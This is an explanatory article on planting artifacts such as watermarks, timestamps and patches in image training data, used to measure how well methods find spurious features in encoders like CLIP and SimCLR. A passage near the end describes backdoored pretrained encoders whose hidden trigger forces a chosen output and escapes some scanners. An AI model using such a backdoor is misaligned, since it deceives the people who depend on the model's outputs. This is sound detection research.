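# Testing the discovery of spurious features in image encoders with planted artifacts

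## Why researchers plant artifacts in training images

A planted artifact is a mark or correlation that experimenters put in a known place in an image model's training data to test methods that search trained models for spurious features. A spurious feature is something in an image that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion. A classifier that responds to the ruler can score very well, because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same rulers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that average accuracy then overstates how well the model will do on images from other sources.

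Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in early twentieth-century Germany. Hans was responding to involuntary cues from the people around him and failed when he could not see the questioner's face. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine learning. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), spurious correlations have two origins. Some exist in the world, where waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Researchers who plant an artifact deliberately create a correlation of the second kind.

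### Image encoders and how they learn

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Other programs use these numbers, for instance to classify the image, find objects in it or write a caption. Many programs can use the same encoder, so a spurious feature in it can spread to all of them.

The simplest way to train an image encoder uses class labels. The network predicts the class of each image, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The activations just before the final prediction then serve as the encoder's output.

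In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder map each batch of *N* images and their *N* captions into a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs. A user can then classify an image without further training by comparing its vector with those of the class names.

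SimCLR needs neither labels nor captions. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, crop, recolour and blur each image twice at random, which gives 2*N* views per batch, and train the network to match the two views of one image. For a view *i* and its partner *j* the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

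Here *z* is a vector that a small extra network computes from the encoder's output, sim is cosine similarity, and *τ* is a constant. The loss is low when a view lies close to its partner and far from the other 2(*N* − 1) views. After training, the researchers discard the extra network and keep the encoder.

The training objective affects which artifacts help an encoder lower its loss. Suppose the images of one class carry a timestamp. In supervised training, using the stamp directly lowers the error. In CLIP, it helps only if the captions of stamped images differ from other captions. SimCLR doesn't use class labels, so the stamp helps only if it appears in both crops and distinguishes the image from the rest of the batch. A similar shortcut occurs naturally because two crops of one image usually share a colour distribution, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. Chen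 and colleagues suspected that networks would take this shortcut, and concluded that random cropping needs to be combined with strong colour distortion.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neuron here is one entry in the list of activations at some layer. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to inspect, so many researchers look for directions instead. They treat the activations for one image as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and assume that each feature moves the point in a particular direction when it is present. The space can represent many more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at a time.

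A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild an encoder's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form, where **x** is the activation vector:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

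$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(\mathbf{x}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line encodes. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many entries of *f*(**x**) can be exactly zero. The second line decodes, by adding up the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, each weighted by its entry. One entry together with its column is a latent: the column gives its direction in activation space, and the entry gives its strength for that image. Training minimises

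$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises latent activity, with *λ* setting the balance. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) enforce sparsity more directly. Their SAEs have 30,000 latents, keep the 64 largest activations for each image and set the others to zero. Neither version rewards the SAE for learning latents that match something a person would recognise, or for giving a rare watermark its own latent.

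### Two searches without an answer key

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined why encoders represent two images as similar. Their tool, BiLRP, divides a similarity score among pairs of image regions, one from each image. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's score drew on a textual logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR's drew on the trucks. To test whether the logo affected classification, the team trained classifiers on the encoders' outputs to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then inserted a logo into every image so that it no longer indicated the class. Accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while accuracy with SimCLR fell only from 74.8% to 74.5%. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that respond most to text restored CLIP's accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0%.

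PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, also relied on text, matching X-rays of COVID-19 patients by annotations printed on the scans. A diagnostic classifier built on it raised false alarms on 40% of the COVID-negative scans from the more varied of its two data sources. These cases are convincing, but Kauffmann and colleagues have weaker support for calling such effects widespread. They found clear examples in several models but have no estimate of how many artifacts their inspection missed.

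Dreyer and colleagues searched more systematically. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each latent contributed to CLIP's score for the class name on about 200 images of that class. They approximated the contribution of latent *j* by its activation times the gradient of the score, *a<sub>j</sub>* ∂*y*/∂*a<sub>j</sub>*, which estimates how far the score would drop if the latent were zero. On images from outside the class that still scored high, they flagged latents whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above the average for the class. Manual review identified 76 cases of words with several meanings (a crane is a bird and a machine), 78 of compound nouns, 21 of text in the image and 57 of spurious correlations. A separate search, for strongly active latents that matched no name on a long list of object classes, found latents for watermarks and image captions.

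So most of the several hundred surprises concern how CLIP handles class names, rather than spurious features in the sense used here. The team's test set for spurious correlations also includes 50 artifacts that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. More importantly, the procedure could overlook some shortcuts. If nearly every image of a class carries the same watermark, the watermark latent will contribute strongly throughout the class, so its average will be high and a watermarked image from elsewhere will not stand out. The filter also drops any latent with fewer than ten active images. The procedure might therefore miss some of the strongest shortcuts and some of the rarest, and Dreyer and colleagues had no way to count them.

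### What a planted artifact adds

The missing quantity is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found}+\text{missed}}$$

Researchers can check each spurious feature they find by hand, but for an encoder trained on natural photographs, nobody knows how many they missed. Existing catalogues of spurious features do not provide that number. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* warns that most test sets derive from models trained on ImageNet and may leave out correlations in CLIP's own training data. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the average embedding of each ImageNet class as a proxy for the true feature. This is reasonable for classes but does not help with artifacts, because a class average blends the object with whatever tends to accompany it.

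Without a list of the true features, researchers can mistake a poor result for a good one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activation vectors generated from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally pass for a decent result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, the top-*k* design that Dreyer and colleagues also use, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. These percentages may not carry over to image encoders, but the experimenters could detect the failure only because they had chosen the directions themselves.

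Planting artifacts gives researchers a little control over the features in real images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) adds spurious features, such as a yellow square in the top left corner, because the experimenters have no access to the true features of real data. Each planted mark is a known feature that a discovery method should report. If the method fails to report it, that counts as a miss, and researchers can calculate a miss rate over many marks and trained models.

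A small exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is a basic version of such a test. It trains a model on images in which a white 5 × 5 corner square goes with the label "automobile". The model reaches 98.0% accuracy with the square and 63.0% without it, so it has learned to rely on the square. The exercise then measures how often a heatmap of the regions that matter to the model peaks where the square is placed. One heatmap method, Grad-CAM, peaks there on 100% of marked images, but also on 92% of clean ones, which have no square. The textbook takes this as a sign that the model still relies on that spot. But a heatmap method that favours corners in any model would produce the same number. Only a control model, trained in the same way but with no reason to use the artifact, can rule that out, and the textbook keeps one for comparison.

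### Levels of recovery

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) pasted timestamps onto 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, to encourage their models to treat the stamp as a sign of melanoma. Saying that a method "found the artifact" can mean several things.

| Term | What it requires | With the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The activations carry the artifact | A simple classifier on the activations tells stamped images from unstamped ones |
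| Isolated | One latent or neuron responds to it | One latent is active on stamped images and silent on others |
| Flagged | The method singles out that unit without being told of the artifact | The latent appears on the method's list of suspects |
| Named | The method describes it correctly in words | The description reads "printed date", not "dark lesion" |
| Used (a separate question) | The artifact changes the model's output | Adding the stamp raises the melanoma score |

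An artifact can be in the dataset without reaching the network. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that many carton photographs in ImageNet have a timestamp in one corner, but the usual centre crop cuts it off before the network receives the image.

Planting an artifact, such as a timestamp, makes it easy to check whether the artifact is encoded, because the experimenter can compare activations for the same image with and without it. The difference also gives the artifact's true direction. Pahde and colleagues used such pairs to judge two estimates of that direction. The weights of a linear classifier separated stamped from unstamped images better, but the difference between the two groups' average activations was closer to the true direction. Even a classifier that detects the timestamp perfectly may have weights that point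 in the wrong direction, because they also reflect unrelated signals that help separate the groups.

In practice, the most important step is going from isolating an artifact in a latent to flagging that latent for attention. An experimenter who knows about a timestamp can look up the latent that responds to it, but someone auditing an unfamiliar encoder would not know to look for it among 30,000 latents. To name what a latent responds to, Dreyer and colleagues choose the best match from a fixed list, so every latent receives a label even if none fits. *S²COPE* (2026) instead generates its descriptions freely. On skin images with coloured calibration patches, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without being given any artifact names, which counts as naming the artifact.

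A trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label in its data, a distinction that *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes formally. One way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to change the images. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) watermarks every training image of the digit 6, then tests the model on a set in which 20% of images from all classes carry the watermark, so that it no longer predicts the digit. Another way is to change a latent in the SAE. Stevens and colleagues encode the activations, alter one entry, decode, add back the part of the original that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and compare the model's output before and after.

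How much a spurious feature in an encoder reduces accuracy depends partly on the classifier that uses the encoder's output. Dreyer and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on embeddings from a medical CLIP model and found that latents for a reddish background were among its most influential inputs. Adding red to the images cut accuracy on melanomas by about 21 percentage points. They then trained a second classifier on the same embeddings with random shifts along the red direction. This reduced the loss to about 5 points, even though the encoder was unchanged and still encoded the red hue.

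## Designing and inserting an artifact

The experimenter has to choose the artifact's appearance, size and position, whether all copies are identical, which class receives it, and how often. These choices affect whether the encoder learns the artifact and how hard the artifact is to find afterwards, so a discovery method can do well on one design and poorly on another.

### Form

Many marks enter an image through one formula. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the marked image as

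$$x' = (1-M)\,x + M\Delta$$

Here *x* is the original image, Δ is the pattern, and the mask *M* has a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel. Where *M* is 1, the pattern replaces the image, producing an opaque patch. Where *M* is 0.3, the result is 30% pattern and 70% image, producing a translucent watermark. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* instead adds the pattern to the image and clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The strength of the mark then depends on the image underneath, so a white square has no effect on a corner that is already white.

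An opaque patch has an exact outline, so it is easy to check whether a heatmap points at it, but it also hides whatever was underneath. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) used FunnyBirds, a framework that renders artificial birds in 3D scenes, to produce the same scene with and without a green box. In some scenes the box covers the beak, so the beak is also missing from one of the two images. They used a thousand pairs to dilute this effect. For skin images, they cut bright reflections out of real photographs, using a heatmap as the mask *M*, and laid them over clean images. These reflections look natural, but any error in the heatmap carries over into them.

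A translucent watermark leaves the content visible. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use ImageNet-W, which lays translucent text over ImageNet photographs, to obtain pairs of images that differ only in the watermark. They found that DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, is robust to the watermark, and they describe CLIP and its relative SigLIP as sensitive to text. A text watermark may therefore be a poor test on DINOv2, because a search for features that change the output could correctly find none.

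In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imitated five artifacts that data collection can introduce by accident. They blurred everything outside a central circle, dimmed the centre of the picture, shifted the hue within a stripe, replaced random pixels within a stripe, and printed a text watermark. The dimming is strongest in the middle and fades outwards, so it has no edge that would show up in a heatmap.

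| Form | Makes a search easier | Makes a search harder |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | Exact outline, strong signal | Hides content, so its effect mixes with the loss of that content |
| Translucent watermark | Content stays visible | Pixel values vary with the image underneath |
| Timestamp | People recognise it and have a word for it | Small; digits vary; a crop can cut it off |
| Dark or blurred border, as from a lens | Large, always in the same place | Contains no object; a centre crop can remove it |
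| Brightness shift | Changes many pixels | No outline; easy to mistake for ordinary lighting |
| Replaced background | Large; ordinary words describe it | Every image has some background, so no unmarked version exists |

### Size, position and variation

Models rely more on larger marks. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that a network's preference for a feature rose linearly with the number of pixels it covered and with its colour deviation. When signal strength was equal, the network had no preference for colour, shape or texture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), a network favoured the larger of two shapes even when the larger one predicted the label less well. Enlarging a mark therefore makes the model more likely to use it and probably makes the mark easier for the search to find, so success with large marks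 is only weak evidence that the search would find small ones.

An artifact's size and position affect different search methods differently. Lin and colleagues scored how well the region highlighted by a heatmap matched the artifact, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. On one network, widening a square in the corner from 20 to 60 pixels lowered the score for plain backpropagation from 0.54 to 0.27. With the square at random positions, the score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. The score for occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, rose from 0.44 to 0.54 in the corner but fell from 0.37 to 0.10 at random positions. A test with only one size and position could therefore rank either method higher.

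Copies of an artifact can also vary in content. Zhou and colleagues' watermark consists of "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) controls variation more strictly by drawing its watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels, from one of two banks of random patterns. The mark is easy to memorise with 2 patterns per bank but takes much more of the model's capacity with 50.

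An artifact that varies may be harder to find than a fixed one. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* breaks images into 400 learned patterns and removes those that overlap most with a watermark, choosing the number that makes a retrained classifier perform best. That number was about 4 for a signature fixed in one corner, about 11 for a fixed stripe, and about 23 for a dotted line that changed place. Similarly, an SAE can represent identical copies of an artifact with one latent but may split varied copies across several. In that case, no single latent responds to the artifact even though the encoder carries it.

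### Which class

If the target class is easy to recognise, the model can classify it without relying much on the planted artifact. Bareeva and colleagues therefore made four of their ten bird classes identical except for the beak, then planted background objects in one of the four. They also put at least ten background objects in every scene. Otherwise, the number of objects would have become a second, unintended artifact that the scores would not have measured.

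The mark can also become entangled with a class during training. In another experiment, the team paired a green box with class 1. After training, class 1 images without the box also moved one network's activations strongly along the box's direction. In such a network, a latent for the box could also respond to the class.

### How often

The injection rate is the share of the target class's training images that carry the artifact, and the prevalence is the share of all training images that carry it. Neither measures how closely the mark and the label go together. For that, a convenient measure is phi, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

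$$\phi = \frac{P(a,y)-P(a)P(y)}{\sqrt{P(a)(1-P(a))\,P(y)(1-P(y))}}$$

Here *a* means that an image carries the mark, and *y* means that it belongs to the target class. Phi is 0 when mark and class are independent, 1 when they coincide exactly, and negative when the mark is rarer inside the class than outside it. *UNMASK* counts an attribute as an artifact whenever *P*(*y*|*a*) differs from *P*(*y*). For a single mark and a single class, this is equivalent to phi not being 0.

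Take a training set of 10,000 images with 10% in the target class, and put the mark on 40% of that class and nowhere else. Then 400 images carry it, the prevalence is 4%, and

$$\phi = \frac{0.04-0.04\times0.1}{\sqrt{0.04\times0.96\times0.1\times0.9}} \approx 0.61$$

Now take two equal classes, with the mark on 80% of one and 20% of the other. Half of all images carry it, and

$$\phi = \frac{0.4-0.5\times0.5}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times0.5\times0.5}} = 0.60$$

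The correlations are almost the same, but the mark is more than twelve times as common in the set with equal classes. Reporting only an "injection rate of 40%" or "of 80%" omits most of this information.

The difference affects how much accuracy the classifier gains from using the mark. In the set with the small target class, a rule that looks only at the mark is right on 94% of images, 4 points better than always answering "not the target". With equal classes, the same kind of rule is right on 80%, 30 points better than a constant answer. Prevalence also matters for an SAE, even though it is trained without labels. Korznikov and colleagues found, on artificial data, that SAEs recover mostly the frequent directions, so the mark is probably harder to isolate at 4% prevalence.

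When only the target class carries the mark, the formula shortens to

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-p)}{1-rp}}$$

where *r* is the injection rate and *p* is the share of images in the target class. Phi then never exceeds √*r*, so the timestamps that Pahde and colleagues pasted onto 1% of their melanoma images have a phi of at most 0.1. The table applies the definitions to three published designs as well as the two examples.

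| Design | Images in target class | Marked in target class | Marked elsewhere | Prevalence | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a small target class | 10% | 40% | 0% | 4% | 0.61 |
| Example with two equal classes | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.60 |
| *Revisiting Explainable AI*: watermark on every 6 | about 10% | 100% | 0% | about 10% | 1.00 |
| Bareeva and colleagues: background objects | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 0.69 |
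| Bareeva and colleagues: green box, labels changed | 67% | 25% | 0% | 17% | 0.32 |

### Marks that the model ignores

The green box has the lowest phi in the table, yet the networks depended on it heavily. Bareeva and colleagues put the box on 33% of the birds of class 0 and relabelled those birds as class 1. The three networks they trained classified about 99% of clean birds correctly, but only 6–27% of birds with the box. Their heatmaps placed 23–37% of the relevance on the box. In the design with background objects, where phi is 0.69, only 4–5% fell on the objects. The box and the objects differ in size, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. The gap arises because the relabelled birds look like class 0 in every other respect, so a network can fit their labels only by using the box. The birds with extra objects still have the correct beak, so a network can classify them without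 using the objects.

Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a model may ignore a perfectly predictive mark if the original content also predicts the label. Their example was an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), who had paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and argued that a correct explanation should point only to the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those images and found that it could classify them from the animal alone, from the background alone or from both, so nobody could say which explanation was correct. Likewise, when a search fails to report such a mark, the reason may be that the model wasn't using it.

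Their remedy is to make the content less informative by reassigning labels. With two classes, the experimenter keeps each label with probability *r*, flips it otherwise, and then inserts the mark according to the new label. Without the mark, no model can average better than

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

If *r* is 0.7, a model that uses only the content can average at most 70% accuracy, so one that averages 95% must be using the mark. If *r* is 0.5, the content is useless. On a small test set, a model can exceed these limits by chance, but rarely by much. For example, on 200 images with *r* at 0.5, a model that ignores the mark has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60%.

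Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species, with *r* at 0.5. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the team evaluated explanations only on those. In another experiment, they raised *r* from 0.5 to 1 in steps. For the watermark, the attribution method SHAP gave the marked region less weight as *r* rose, which would be expected if the networks were relying more on the birds. The other artifact types showed no such trend, so this is only modest evidence that the networks made that shift.

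Even with reassigned labels, a model can rely on a mark's absence. If only positive images carry a watermark, the model may predict "negative" because the region where the watermark would appear is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region where any class could have carried a mark. They found that heatmaps often located the watermark's region better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. A search that lists active latents could similarly miss a model's reliance on absence, because a missing mark need not activate any latent.

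When labels are reassigned at *r* = 0.5, half the birds have the wrong label, and the mark does not have to compete with the image content as it normally would in natural data. A search that succeeds under these conditions has passed a fairly easy test. Reassignment also works only through labels. A SimCLR encoder does not use labels, so reassignment merely changes which images carry the mark. For CLIP, the experimenter would have to rewrite captions.

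A gentler option is to keep the labels true and make the content harder to use. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shrinks the birds in its pictures by 40% so that the background has more influence. This can work because a model's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract as well as how reliably it predicts the label. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a model relied more on an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 than on a difficult one with a predictivity of 0.9. For the same reason, a model may not use a mark that is hard to detect, even if the mark predicts the label perfectly.

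### Planted backgrounds

The best-known planted background is in Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how they cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection of labelled bird species, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. Seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests, so a search that returns "trees" for the land background is correct.

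The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The water background has an injection rate of 95%, a prevalence of 26% and a phi of about 0.87. *AIM* (2025) also describes a version in which every background matches the bird, so no training image shows whether the label refers to the bird or the background.

Backgrounds are easy to name. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a search that uses neither bird nor background labels, often returned words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees" for the Waterbirds test images. The frequency of these words shows that the search can pick up scenery. It is much weaker evidence that the search detected a link between scenery and bird type, because backgrounds and bird types are evenly mixed in that test set.

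Finding a clean direction for the background is harder. Zaigrajew and colleagues first compared random images with and without a given background, but the resulting directions matched the birds instead, as one would expect when 85% of the training images with water show waterbirds. They had to compare landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and do the same for waterbirds. Even then, the directions for "water" and "land" were near opposites, since every image has one or the other, and the team moved its Waterbirds results to an appendix. In any design with a high phi, a method that compares marked images with unmarked ones can likewise find the class instead of the artifact.

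### Test sets

A designer also needs test images in which the mark and the class relate differently than in training. In the example with two equal classes, one model might recognise the content perfectly while another uses only the mark.

| Test set | Content only | Mark only |
|---|---|---|
| Mark kept as in training (80% and 20%) | 100% | 80% |
| Mark removed from all images | 100% | 50% |
| Mark moved to the other class (20% and 80%) | 100% | 20% |
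| Mark independent of class (50% and 50%) | 100% | 50% |

Real models fall between these extremes. High accuracy on images that keep the mark doesn't show whether the model relies on it. The same problem arises with a classifier that responds to rulers beside skin lesions. Removing the mark shows how much the model depended on its presence, but the result can be falsely reassuring when the mark was rare. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* reports that accuracy hardly changed on clean images but dropped significantly when every test image carried the pattern.

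Moving the mark to images of another class makes it conflict directly with their content. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses pictures of dog breeds in which each breed has two backgrounds in training, and the test set swaps them. Researchers can arrange natural artifacts in the same way. In a skin-lesion set that Zaigrajew and colleagues use, rulers appear in 81% of malignant and 31% of benign training images, but in 8% of malignant and 86% of benign test images. Phi between rulers and malignancy goes from about 0.41 in training to about −0.67 in testing.

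The comparison is fairest when the mark is independent of class, because each class then contains both marked and unmarked images. The Waterbirds test set does this with backgrounds, splitting each type of bird evenly between land and water.

An artifact can also lower accuracy by hiding part of the image, even if the model never learned to use the artifact. When Bareeva and colleagues laid a reflection over every skin image in their test set, one network's accuracy fell from 83% to 50% and another's from 80% to 20%. Part of that loss may come from the reflection obscuring the lesion. To separate this effect from learned reliance on the artifact, an experimenter can train a control model on images that carry the artifact just as often but independently of class, and run it on the same test sets.

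## How many marked images an encoder needs before it learns the mark

An experimenter has to show that the encoder learned a planted mark before counting a miss against a search method, because a method should not be expected to report a mark the encoder never learned. The number of marked images is not enough to show this. In one experiment below, three marked images among 50,000 had a measurable effect, but when Bareeva and colleagues put extra background objects in half the images of a class, their networks made little use of the objects.

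### Checking that the encoder learned the mark

The most direct check adds the mark to clean test images and measures how far the output moves. If *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the model's predicted probability that image *x* belongs to the target class *c*, and *x*′ is the same image with the mark, the effect on that image is

$$\Delta(x) = f_c(x') - f_c(x)$$

Images from other classes are the most useful here, because the model already gives the target class a high probability on images from that class. Alternatively, the experimenter can compare accuracy on test images with and without the mark.

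Both measures need a control model, because a mark can change the output even of a model that never trained on it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* reports this for networks whose training data contained no marks at all: adding a pattern to the test images still lowered their accuracy, most clearly with the strongest patterns. The effect of learning is what remains after subtracting the control model's average:

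$$\text{learned effect} = \overline{\Delta}_{\text{trained with marks}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{control}}$$

An encoder has no class output, so the experimenter has to look at its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces. A simple classifier that can tell marked images from unmarked ones by their embeddings shows that the encoder encodes the mark, but not that it learned the mark in training, because encoders also encode marks that were absent from their training data. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, stamped one mark on 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In an encoder trained without the mark, which serves as the baseline, the average cosine similarity between the images' embeddings rose from 0.22 to 0.29. In an encoder deliberately trained to respond to the mark, it rose from 0.24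 to 0.99.

The second encoder contained a backdoor, a hidden response to a planted mark (the trigger) that makes the model give a chosen result whatever else the image shows. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on one such encoder, for house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. The backdoor's target was a picture of a house number. Two existing scanners detected the backdoor in the house-number classifier but missed it in the other two. An experimenter who tests only one classifier could likewise wrongly conclude that the encoder had not learned the mark.

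### Training on labels: a handful of images can be enough

The most systematic counts for supervised training come from *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, published in 2022. The team used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They added a pattern to between 0 and 5,000 training images of one class (0 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10) and trained five networks for each setting. Of the seven patterns, three were small marks, three were random noise of increasing strength over the whole image, and one resembled the digit 1.

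Their spurious score is the share of test images on which the pattern raises the target class's probability by more than a threshold *ε*:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\#\{x : f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \varepsilon\}}{\#\{x\}}$$

They set *ε* to one divided by the number of classes, so a test image counts if its probability rises by more than 10 percentage points. Because the score uses test images, a network cannot score highly just by memorising the marked training images.

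With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images on all three datasets, for both target classes the team examined. In some cases, one marked image among 60,000 was enough. For CIFAR-10, three images correspond to an injection rate of 0.06%, a prevalence of 0.006% and a phi of only about 0.02. Bareeva and colleagues' background objects had a phi of 0.69 but much less influence, so phi is a poor guide to whether a network will learn a mark.

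But these very low counts apply to a pattern that changes every pixel, which few watermarks do. The small marks generally scored lower. For each pattern, the team measured the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the original and marked images. On CIFAR-10 this distance ranged from 0.84 for the smallest mark to 23.2 for the strongest noise. Across the seven patterns, its correlation with the average spurious score was 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on MNIST and 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST. Seven patterns is a small sample, but the correlation is strong enough to make the figure of one to three images unreliable for a faint timestamp.

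The threshold also depends on the measure. Accuracy on marked images from other classes began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images, or roughly 0.02–0.2% of the training set. The spurious score first rose with fewer marked images, as expected. A rise of 10 percentage points in the target class's probability counts towards the score, but it changes the predicted class only if the target overtakes every other class. A test that defines learning by lost accuracy will therefore miss some marks that already shift the output.

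The team repeated the experiment with natural features, using NICO++, a collection whose images have an object label and a context such as grass, water or dim light. They removed every training image with a given context, then put back a few from a single object class. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on the result and counted how often it assigned test images of other objects in that context to that class. Ten images had a significant effect in five of nine trials, so ten can be enough for a natural context too, but not reliably.

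#### Why so few can suffice

The paper also analyses a simplified case, linear regression with unlimited data, which helps to explain these results. Two equally common classes have labels +1 and −1. The image content is a vector **x**<sub>inv</sub> for one class and −**x**<sub>inv</sub> for the other, with noise of variance *σ*²<sub>inv</sub>. Some images of the positive class also carry a mark **x**<sub>sp</sub>, in separate dimensions with noise of variance *σ*²<sub>sp</sub>. For a rare mark and no regularisation, solving the paper's equations shows that the mark raises the model's prediction by approximately

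$$\Delta \approx u\,\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = q\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{sp}}\rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}, \qquad u = \frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2}$$

Here *q* is the prevalence of the mark, and *s* is *q* times the mark's signal-to-noise ratio, so a strong mark can make up for being rare. If that ratio is 500, a prevalence of 0.2% makes *s* equal to 1 and gives half the maximum effect. If the mark's dimensions contain no noise, *s* is infinite and the mark has its full effect at any prevalence above zero. The maximum is *u*, which measures how much uncertainty the content leaves about the label. When the content separates the classes cleanly, *u* is close to 0 and even a frequent mark has little effect.

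These formulas describe linear regression, so they cannot predict how many marked images a deep network needs. They do fit the observations that networks learned strong patterns from very few images and made little use of Bareeva and colleagues' background objects when the birds' beaks still identified the class.

How much an encoder relies on the mark also depends on its training settings. Regularisation penalises large weights, which in the linear model has the same effect as adding noise to the mark. In the real networks, suitable amounts of weight decay (a common form of regularisation) or random input noise lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, though neither removed the effect completely. Two laboratories could therefore plant the same mark at the same rate but, with different training settings, produce one encoder that relies on it heavily and another that barely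 responds to it. Each new encoder therefore needs to be checked, even if the marking rate comes from an earlier study.

### Two answers from one set of networks

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog images in a dataset of three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles). They trained a small network from scratch at each of 17 injection rates from 0% to 100%, and measured accuracy on ships with the square and on dogs without it.

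Accuracy on ships with the square fell quickly as the injection rate rose, with the networks calling more and more of them dogs, but accuracy on dogs without the square stayed high until nearly all the training dogs carried it. At intermediate rates, an experimenter who adds the mark to images of other classes would therefore conclude that the network had learned it, while one who removes it from images of the target class could conclude that it had not.

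The gap comes from the training data. As long as some training dogs lack the square, the network still has to recognise dogs by their appearance, so it can classify a dog without a square. But the square never appears on a ship in training, so nothing counteracts its association with dogs. Adding the mark to images of other classes is therefore a more sensitive check than testing without the mark, which shows whether the network can still classify the image by its content alone.

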